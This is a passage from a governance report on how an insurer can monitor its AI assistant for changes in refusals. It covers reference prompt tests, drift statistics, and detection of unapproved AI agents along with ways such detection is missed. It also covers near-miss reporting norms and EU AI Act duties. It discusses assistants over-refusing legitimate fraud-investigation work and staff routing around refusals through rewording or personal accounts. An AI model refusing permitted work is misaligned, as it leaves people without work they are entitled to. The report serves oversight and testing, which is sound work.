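A reference prompt set is a fixed list of requests the insurer sends to the assistant on a schedule and whenever it learns of an update. It should include plain questions investigators need answered, such as how a staged-accident ring makes its claims look genuine, and requests the assistant ought to refuse, such as guessing a claimant's health from social media posts. Without the second group, the insurer could detect new refusals but not whether the assistant had stopped refusing requests it should refuse.

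If the assistant starts refusing a reference prompt, the organization should keep the prompt's wording, because the test is meant to find such refusals. If the work changes, the compliance team can add prompts and report their results separately.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes a broader version of this approach for companies that build software on outside models. A company writes down what the model must do, groups its test prompts by risk, and sets a minimum score for each group. If a new version falls short in any group, the company reviews it before adopting it. This works when the company can choose when to switch versions. If the provider changes a model already in use without notice, a failed test can only lead the company to review the change or move to another model.

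The researchers tested the idea by hand on seven Claude models, using 25 programming prompts and running each three to five times. Sonnet 4 wrote database code that passed every test, but its code failed a security check the next day. The researchers suspect an unannounced change in the provider's systems, although randomness could also explain a single failure. In another test, three models returned an empty data file because of security concerns, while the older Haiku 3.5 had filled it in. A program that checked only the file's format would have counted the empty file as an answer, so the insurer has to score the content the assistant delivered.

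#### Measuring drift

The simplest measure of drift is the share of prompts whose outcome changes between two runs. Some outcomes will change even if the model hasn't, so the insurer first needs to run the set twice on the same version. Suppose the set has 200 prompts, and 6 outcomes differ between those two runs. After an update, 18 differ from the first run.

- Ordinary variation: 6 ÷ 200 = 3 percent
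- Change after the update: 18 ÷ 200 = 9 percent
- Estimated drift: 9 − 3 = 6 percentage points

The estimate is uncertain because both counts are small. If the two comparisons are independent, the standard error is √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 200 + 0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 200), or about 2.4 points, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 11 points. The assistant has probably changed, but the insurer can't tell whether the change is trivial or large.

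The answer also depends on how much outcomes ordinarily vary. Kaplan cites earlier work on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave inconsistent answers to 2.8 and 7 percent of repeated questions. At 7 percent, the insurer would expect 14 of its 200 outcomes to differ by chance, and 18 would not be unusual.

Kaplan recommends stating the smallest change that a test would detect 80 percent of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. In the insurer's example that is about 6.6 points, so a smaller change could easily be missed. Detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many prompts. Kaplan used a set of 35 harmful requests to test whether models still refused, and the smallest change he could reliably detect with it ranged from 11 to 23 points. In his experiments, most of the noise came from the models' randomness and only 2 to 16 percent came from the AI system that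 scored their answers. The insurer would therefore gain more from adding prompts than from improving the scoring.

Test results should include the direction and subject of the changes as well as their total number. If nine prompts went from answered to refused and nine went the other way, the refusal rate would stay the same even though 18 outcomes had changed. Ten changes among 20 fraud prompts would be much more alarming than ten spread across the whole set. In a preliminary test by Kaplan, the overall score for seven kinds of behavior didn't change, although two of the seven had clearly shifted.

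#### Running the test

The reference prompts need to go through the supplier's assistant with its usual instructions and settings, as real requests do. With fallback on, a prompt that Fable refuses and Opus answers could count as answered. To catch these refusals, the insurer could read the usage record or run a second version of the test with fallback turned off. Turning it off may also make repeated runs more reliable, since Anthropic uses a conversation's content to recognize that it has already fallen back, and might send an identical prompt straight to Opus if it arrives within the next hour.

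Badagi and colleagues argue for testing continuously, not only at releases, because a provider may update a model without notice. They also consider a single good result weak evidence. But frequent testing produces false alarms. If each weekly test had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the insurer would get two or three a year from an assistant that never changed. Rerunning the test before investigating would eliminate most of them.

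The insurer should compare each run with the results from when it approved the assistant, as well as with the previous run. If the outcome of one more prompt changed each week, no weekly comparison would look unusual, but after 20 weeks, 20 outcomes would differ from the approved results. Comparing each run only with the previous one would repeat the pattern Vaughan found at NASA, where damage that engineers had already accepted became the standard for the next flight.

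Running 200 prompts five times each would add 1,000 requests a week to the roughly 20,000 that the insurer's staff send, which is a modest increase. Writing good prompts and scoring partial answers would probably take more effort. Chishti and colleagues chose their prompts by imagining what might go wrong, and they acknowledge that they cannot show that such a list covers enough.

### What each method would catch

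The table shows whether each method could reveal a change in the assistant despite workarounds and other forms of concealment. Its entries are inferred from how the methods work, because no known study has compared them.

| What hides the change | Refusal log | Retry pairs | Reference prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reword refused questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff split a task after a refusal | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
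| Staff move to another approved tool | Yes, until they go there first | Only with connected records | Yes |
| Staff move to a personal account | Yes, until they go there first | No | Yes |
| Templates avoid the refusal | No | No | Yes |
| Software switches models | Yes, if it records every attempt | No | Yes, if it records every attempt |
| A safeguard stops working | Only as a fall in refusals | No | Yes |
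| Answers get worse without a refusal | No | No | Only if someone grades the answers |

Reference prompts do best because they don't depend on what staff do. But every "yes" in that column assumes that the set includes a prompt on the affected subject. If the assistant began to refuse questions about forged repair invoices and no prompt mentioned invoices, the test would miss the change, while the refusal log could catch it on the first day. Reference prompts also don't show how staff are coping. An assistant could fail ten prompts that nobody needs, or one that investigators rely on every hour, and only records of real work would show which.

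### Detecting unapproved AI

None of these methods shows where an employee goes after leaving the approved assistant. Some companies try to find out by looking for AI software on work computers. In November 2026, Canale and Soulis published an evaluation of Agent Detector, their open-source program for finding unapproved AI agents on Windows. It checks installed software, settings, traces of recent use and which programs are connected to known AI services, but it doesn't read conversations.

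The researchers tested Agent Detector on 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless workloads, with five runs of each. Three of the harmless workloads were "behavioral twins", the same programs as three of the agents but connected to a service unrelated to AI. Two simpler detectors, which looked only for programs that kept an internet connection open and ran commands, flagged all three twins. Agent Detector flagged none of the harmless workloads and found every agent in at least three of the five runs.

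These results are close to a best case. The test ran on a single computer, and the scans started seconds after each agent did, whereas scans would normally run once an hour. The researchers had also corrected the detector after seeing its mistakes on some of the same cases. When they scanned at random moments while one agent was working on and off, only 15 of 40 scans found it. In separate tests, the detector missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a Linux system running on the Windows computer, and one that reached its model through an unknown intermediary.

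Agent Detector's deliberate exclusion of web browsers matters more to the insurer than any of these misses. The researchers left web chatbots to the tools that already filter a company's web traffic, so an investigator who pastes a refused question into a personal web chatbot would not appear in Agent Detector's results. Web filters might record her visit if she used the office network, but not if she used her own phone. Even a perfect detector would show only that she had used another tool, not that she had done so because of a refusal.

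### The costs of watching

All these records except the reference prompts also document what employees do. An entry with an analyst's name and the category "cyber" can look like an accusation, even though studying attacks is her job. Canale and Soulis point out that even hourly scans that record only tool names produce a timeline of when each person works with an agent.

Storing prompts creates another risk, because an investigator's prompts may include claimants' bank details, descriptions of their injuries and unproven suspicions about them. If a company copies every prompt into a monitoring system, it must protect a second copy of this information, and more people have access to it.

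Monitoring could also drive investigators to personal accounts, and logged refusals would then fall only because the work had moved elsewhere. Canale and Soulis make a similar argument against blocking unapproved agents, which they think would push people toward personal devices. Their program shows a notice that the user has to acknowledge, whereas Microsoft's guidance for its own detection of AI agents, which they quote, says that users "are not notified or affected".

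The law may require organizations to be open about this monitoring. Canale and Soulis explain that French employers must tell employees about it in advance, and that those with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council. In their view, clicking on a notice doesn't amount to consent under EU data protection law, because employees are rarely free to refuse their employer.

### Keeping counts without the text

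The insurer can use counts to answer most questions about a change in the assistant. Compliance needs to know that refusals of fraud questions rose from 10 to 30 a week, but it usually doesn't need to know who asked them. The insurer could keep weekly totals by tool, category and task type, and combine the totals for small teams so that nobody can work out who was refused.

Some existing products come close to this. In Claude Code's monitoring data, Anthropic leaves out the text of prompts by default but keeps their length and a code that links each prompt to the events that followed. Elastic, whose software collects such data, lists refusals as a separate type of event from errors. A company could therefore count refusals and see whether the next prompt was much shorter, which might mean the user had left out context. The records can still include the user's email address, so leaving out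 the text doesn't make them anonymous. Defaults also vary between products. The monitoring data for Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, covers prompts and responses.

Retry pairs are harder to find without text. The insurer could store a hash, a short code calculated from the text that can't easily be turned back into it. Anthropic does this to remember which conversations have switched models. But a hash matches only identical text, so it would miss every rewording. Alternatively, the software could hold each refused question for ten minutes, compare it with the user's next requests, then delete it and keep only the similarity score. The insurer couldn't check doubtful pairs later, so it would have to test the rule beforehand on a sample that staff had agreed to share.

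If the insurer does keep full conversations, it can at least monitor who reads them. Anthropic's Activity Feed records each use of the system that retrieves them, including the access key used.

Someone has to read a refused question to judge whether the refusal was false, so counts alone aren't enough. An investigator could rewrite the question in equally plain words with an invented claimant, and compliance could add it to the reference set. That would give the insurer a permanent test without storing anyone's personal data. It wouldn't always work, because a phrase in the real claim file may have triggered the refusal, in which case the invented version might get an answer.

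## What would make staff report refusals, and what does the law require?

The insurer can see from its logs that the assistant refused 30 fraud questions last week instead of the usual 10, but it can't tell which of the 30 came from real cases, whether the assistant was wrong to refuse them, or whether the investigators then finished the work on their own phones. Nobody asks the investigators, who know the answers.

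Few staff will have read the provider's policy, which limits what they can judge. An investigator can reliably say whether the question belonged to one of her cases, but someone who knows the provider's rules has to decide whether the refusal was mistaken.

Refusals that staff work around resemble what safety researchers call near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. Aviation and medicine have both tried for decades to get people to report near misses, and aviation has had more success.

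### How aviation collects near misses

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic control clearance and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. Similarly, if a team leader at the insurer mentions a new refusal only to her own team, she leaves the other teams without a warning.

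The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in April 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send it reports voluntarily. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but NASA runs it, because the FAA also punishes people who break aviation rules.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then removes everything that could identify the reporter, returns the part of the form with the name on it as proof of filing, and destroys the original. If the report describes a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, though it can't order anyone to act. After one alert about confusing taxiway markings in Los Angeles, the airport promised to enlarge a painted X and move it.

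Reporters get two kinds of protection. Under a federal regulation that NASA (2016) quotes, the FAA may not use a report, or information derived from it, to punish anyone, except where an accident or a crime is involved. The FAA also waives fines and license suspensions for a violation if the person meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person is unqualified.
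- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

The FAA can still record the violation. But a pilot who thinks he may have broken a rule has a selfish reason to report it promptly, whereas an investigator who has just reworded a question has none.

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and 106,087 in 2023, or about 8,800 a month. By April 2026 it had collected more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented. It is also hard to tell which feature attracts reports, because the neutral recipient, confidentiality and protection from penalties have all been in place since its early days.

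### Why hospital staff don't report

To measure underreporting, researchers need a separate count of what people should have reported. The inspector general's office of the US health department (HHS OIG) had already found that 299 of 770 Medicare patients who left the hospital in October 2018 had suffered harm. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, it asked the hospitals whether their own systems had picked up the harm.

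The hospitals had missed 49 percent of the 266 events they answered questions about, and for another 16 percent the answer was unclear, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). Hospitals seem to have improved, since the share missed in the office's 2012 report was 86 percent, according to TechTarget.

Hospital staff often didn't report patient harm because they didn't think there was anything to report. Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries* reports that staff didn't consider 46 percent of the missed events to be harm. Investigators who see refusals as a nuisance would likewise not think to report them. Asking them to "report problems with the assistant" would be too vague. The insurer would do better to ask for specific things, such as any refusal of a plain question about a current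 case.

Hospitals investigated few of the patient harm events they captured, and fewer still led to improvements, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of 94 captured events to outside authorities. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they had reported 5 of those 15.

Health workers complain that incident forms are long and that they never hear back about their reports. In *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait*, 77.4 percent of those surveyed had filed no incident report in the past 12 months. Lack of feedback discouraged 31.3 percent, and long, complex forms discouraged 30.3 percent. A South African nurse in *Policy implementers’ perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines* felt there was "no point in me reporting something" if nobody replied.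 World Health Organization guidance, quoted in *Incident reporting systems*, recommends setting aside resources to reply to the person who reported.

Fear of superiors may also matter. In the survey in *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians*, only 20 percent of the surgical residents who responded felt that people in authority were open to staff's concerns about patient safety. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*, a 2026 study of operating-room nurses in China, found that most nurses who had seen a near miss had filed no formal report in the previous year. But those who had filed one differed from the others mainly in how well they thought the reporting system worked and how few obstacles they saw, and less in how safe they felt speaking up.

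None of this proves that a shorter form or a reply would produce more reports, because nurses who report may think better of the system after using it and getting answers. The Chinese study suggests testing short forms, protection for reporters and a response to every report in hospitals. It would be sensible for the insurer to test them too.

### A norm for AI refusals

The table sets out a reporting norm for the insurer, based on this evidence. The time limits are illustrative, and no known study has tested the norm's parts together on AI refusals.

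| Part of the norm | What the insurer would do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| One-click report | Put a button beside every refusal and fill in the technical details automatically | Hospital staff complain about long forms; the button is a proposal |
| No penalty for a disclosed rewording | Protect staff who report within 10 days | Aviation has long used a similar rule, but never tested it separately |
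| Fast exception route | Decide within two hours | Proposal |
| Named person who sorts reports | Appoint one person and a deputy from outside the fraud department | ASRS uses independent analysts; the role is a proposal for AI |
| Reply to the reporter | Answer within five working days | Hospital staff say silence discourages them; the effect of replying is uncertain |
| Threshold for contacting the provider | Set a number of refusals or reports in advance | Proposal |

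*Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) recommends similar measures for companies whose employees use personal AI accounts, including near-miss reporting, an approved route and named accountability. It also warns against banning personal accounts without offering a usable alternative. Its model of how much different controls would reduce risk is based on published figures and assumptions, not on measurements inside companies. The model leaves out accountability and training because any number for their effect would have been made up.

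#### The report and the reply

The software already records the time, the tool and the model, so the investigator would only need to add what the question was for, whether she thinks the refusal was wrong, and what she did next. For the last, she could choose from a menu of rewording the question, using another tool, doing the work manually or giving up. The same button should also let her report an answer the assistant should have refused to give.

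Staff have less occasion to report a refusal when the system automatically switches to another model, because their work continues without a pause. In Anthropic's own apps, users can turn off automatic switching for Fable models. A blocked request then stops the conversation until the user edits the message or chooses another model. That pause is a natural moment to press a report button, although staff who get many blocks would find the pauses annoying.

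Someone has to be responsible for the reports. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* points out that companies often offer an organizational chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence would be a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happened. The reviewer at the insurer shouldn't also discipline investigators, for the same reason that the FAA doesn't run ASRS. She could keep each reporter's name only until she has replied. In a small team, though, the details of a case may identify the reporter anyway.

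Judging by the experience of ASRS, most reports won't lead to a change, so the reply should say honestly what happened, even if the supplier never answered. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter with lessons from reports. The insurer could do something similar by sharing a short monthly list of new refusals and any available explanations. This would let teams see that others had the same trouble.

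#### Exceptions

Requesting an exception takes longer than rewording a question, so the insurer could let investigators reword questions for an assigned case and report the rewording afterward. They would need approval only when rewording fails or the task needs a different tool. The reviewer could then approve another tool for that task or decide that the refusal was justified. She couldn't approve anything the provider's terms prohibit.

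Each exception should expire, perhaps after 30 days, and someone should try the original plain question again before renewing it. NASA's managers signed a waiver before every shuttle flight for months, so a signature alone doesn't stop an exception from becoming routine.

#### When to contact the provider

Suppose fraud questions normally produce 10 refusals a week. The insurer could contact its supplier when the count reaches 20, which is just over three standard deviations above normal, or sooner if investigators from three teams report the same new refusal in one week. It would also have good reason to make contact if the assistant refuses, in repeated runs, a reference prompt it used to answer. If a safeguard has stopped working, one confirmed case should be enough to contact the supplier.

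The message should include the date of the change, the counts before and after it, and a made-up question that reproduces the refusal. The insurer should ask whether the supplier or the provider changed the model, a filter or the standing instructions, and whether the new refusals are intentional. If they are intentional, the insurer needs a different tool for this work rather than a correction.

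### Report fatigue and misuse

In the worked example, 200 employees get 80 refusals a day. If they reported every one, each person would file about two reports a week, and many would soon stop. If they reported one in ten, the reviewer would get eight reports a day and each employee would file one about every five weeks.

That is enough for compliance to notice a change. When staff reported only a tenth of the refusals they couldn't get past, compliance needed 30 days to see that refusals had risen by half. If staff also reported a tenth of the refusals they got around by rewording, it would need about four and a half days.

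The software could ask employees about a random sample of refusals. This would show roughly how many refusals interrupted legitimate work, which volunteered reports can't do because people probably report the refusals that irritate them most. If 80 of 100 sampled refusals came from legitimate cases, the true share would probably be within about 8 points of 80 percent, as long as employees who ignored the question had similar refusals to those who answered.

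The worry about excusing misuse is harder to answer. The insurer can't simply copy the ASRS conditions, because they protect only inadvertent violations and employees reword questions on purpose. It could instead protect employees who reworded a question while working on an assigned case, described the task truthfully in the report and filed it on time. It would not protect requests that its policy prohibits, such as asking the AI to guess at a claimant's health.

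Personal accounts fall in between. An investigator who pasted a claim file into a personal account may have caused a data breach, and EU data protection law can require the insurer to notify the authorities within 72 hours of learning about it, whatever it has promised the employee. Reducing the penalty for someone who comes forward quickly still seems wise, since the insurer would otherwise probably never find out.

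An employee helping a fraud ring might report a few rewordings to look honest. This wouldn't gain him much, because the protection would cover only the rewording, and the insurer could still investigate him for fraud. His reports would also draw attention to the cases he was trying to hide.

A no-penalty rule can't fully protect staff, even honest ones. The provider can still enforce its own terms, and colleagues may still think less of someone for using AI.

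### What the EU AI Act requires

Most of the AI Act's duties for deployers concern high-risk systems. Under Annex III, these include systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. An assistant that explains how fraud schemes work is probably not one of them, although the insurer's pricing tools might be.

European Commission's *Article 26* gives the text of these duties. A deployer of a high-risk system must, among other things:

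- follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the provider;
- suspend the system, and notify the provider or distributor and the authorities, if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities;
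- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them.

The Act treats financial institutions as having met the general duty to monitor if they comply with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. They keep the logs as part of the records that law already requires. An insurer would presumably qualify, so its insurance supervisor's expectations may matter more in practice than the wording of Article 26.

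None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start date to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices. Most systems in service by the relevant date will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterward.

Providers have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident (Jones Walker, 2025). The duty starts on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the duty will probably have little practical effect before then.

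#### Does a refusal count?

The table applies these rules to events the insurer might face, as if its assistant were a high-risk system and the duties were already in force. It is an interpretation, since the Act doesn't mention refusals of legitimate work.

| Event | Likely duty for the deployer |
|---|---|
| One refusal delays a case | Keep any log of it |
| Refusals of legitimate work rise sharply | Investigate, and probably inform the provider |
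| The provider changes the system and nobody notices | None the deployer could act on |
| The system starts guessing at claimants' health | Possibly suspend it and notify the provider and the authorities |
| A refusal contributes to someone's death | Report a serious incident |

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An ordinary refusal does not cause harm this serious, but an incident can count even if it leads to the harm indirectly. Standard Intelligence's *Serious incident reporting* gives the example of an AI system whose incorrect medical analysis leads a doctor to make a harmful decision. By the same reasoning, a refusal might count if it delayed urgent treatment.

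A rise in refusals fits better under the duty to inform the provider "where relevant." The provider uses that information in monitoring its product after release. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the Commission has until September 2, 2027, to issue guidance on how providers should plan this monitoring. That guidance could usefully mention refusals.

An older system could come under the Act for the first time if its provider significantly changes the design after December 2027. If the provider doesn't tell the deployer about the change, the deployer may not know that its duties have begun.

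One duty already applies to ordinary assistants. Since the July amendment, providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Training on what a refusal means and how to report it would fit this duty well, although the Act doesn't require a reporting system.

#### Limits on monitoring staff

Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer will have to inform the affected workers and their representatives. A simple count of refusals isn't a high-risk AI system, but Annex III also covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance or behavior. If the insurer used an AI program to rate investigators by their refusals and rewordings, that program could be high-risk even though the assistant was not.

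EU data protection law already limits what employers can do with such records. In general, employers may collect only the data they need for a stated purpose and may not reuse it for an incompatible one. An insurer that told staff it was recording refusals to detect changes in the assistant could have trouble justifying the use of those records in performance reviews. Using them that way would also damage the trust that the reporting norm depends on.

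### Standards and bank guidance

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary. It recommends that organizations monitor AI systems after deployment, including those from outside suppliers, and set up ways for users to report problems. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes a management system for AI that outside auditors can certify. Its controls include event logs and a process for reporting concerns. The insurer could use either to justify a refusal log and a report button, but neither specifies what to do about a refusal.

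Both also work best for AI that the organization knows about. Bello and Hastings argue that the NIST framework doesn't directly address personal accounts, which the company can't see into. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found a similar weakness in the rules for critical infrastructure, which are based on the assumption that risky activity takes place in systems the operator can observe. An organization can therefore appear compliant without the records to prove that its oversight works.

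US bank regulators have more detailed guidance on models in general. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced guidance from 2011. It recommends regular checks that a supplier's model is still reliable and suited to its purpose, even if the supplier won't reveal the code. It gives weight to user feedback and records of exceptions, and calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by independent experts with enough standing to get things changed. A reviewer who tracked refusals and could question the supplier would fit this description well.

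However, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because the technology is new and changing quickly. Banks must rely on their own governance to choose suitable controls. The guidance isn't binding, and regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators plan to ask for public input on generative and agentic AI, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026). For now, a bank that used the same assistant as the insurer would find useful principles in the guidance but no rule about refusals.

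### When would a provider have to disclose a change?

Laws and standards often refer to a "material change" or "substantial modification" without defining how much a system's behavior has to change to qualify. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the European Commission's guidelines set a numerical threshold for modifying general-purpose models, but it is based on computing power and mainly concerns further training, so it misses many changes to filters and system prompts.

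Their proposed disclosure rules would replace these vague terms with three triggers, two of which build on existing EU rules.

| Trigger | What would set it off | What the provider would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Component | A change to a system prompt, classifier, routing rule, tool or computing budget | Log the change publicly within a fixed period |
| Drift | A shift past a set threshold in answers to a large set of prompts | Update its documentation under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI |
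| Capability | A large change in ability, a new dangerous capability, or a significant change in refusals on fixed safety prompts | Repeat the full safety evaluation under the AI Act |

The component trigger would help the insurer most. If the provider tightened a classifier on a Monday and refusals of fraud questions rose on Tuesday, compliance could use a public log to connect the two. The capability trigger refers directly to refusals but might miss this case, because a set of safety prompts may consist mostly of harmful requests, which the model would refuse both before and after the change. The set would catch new refusals of legitimate work only if it included legitimate questions from fields like insurance and security.

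Abraham and Bucknall also propose legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, researchers might have to publish their methods, notify the provider and have no commercial aim. An insurer that tests its own assistant may not meet the last condition, so it might still need permission in its contract.

Aviation, drug and medical device companies already have to disclose certain changes and sometimes re-evaluate their products, which suggests that such rules can work in industries where products keep changing. However, the triggers are still only a proposal and apply mainly to models that a provider hosts itself. In the meantime, the insurer could negotiate some of the same terms with its supplier. The contract could require dated notices of changes to the assistant's instructions and filters, permission to run reference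 prompts, and prompt forwarding of the provider's announcements, though the provider may not announce every change.
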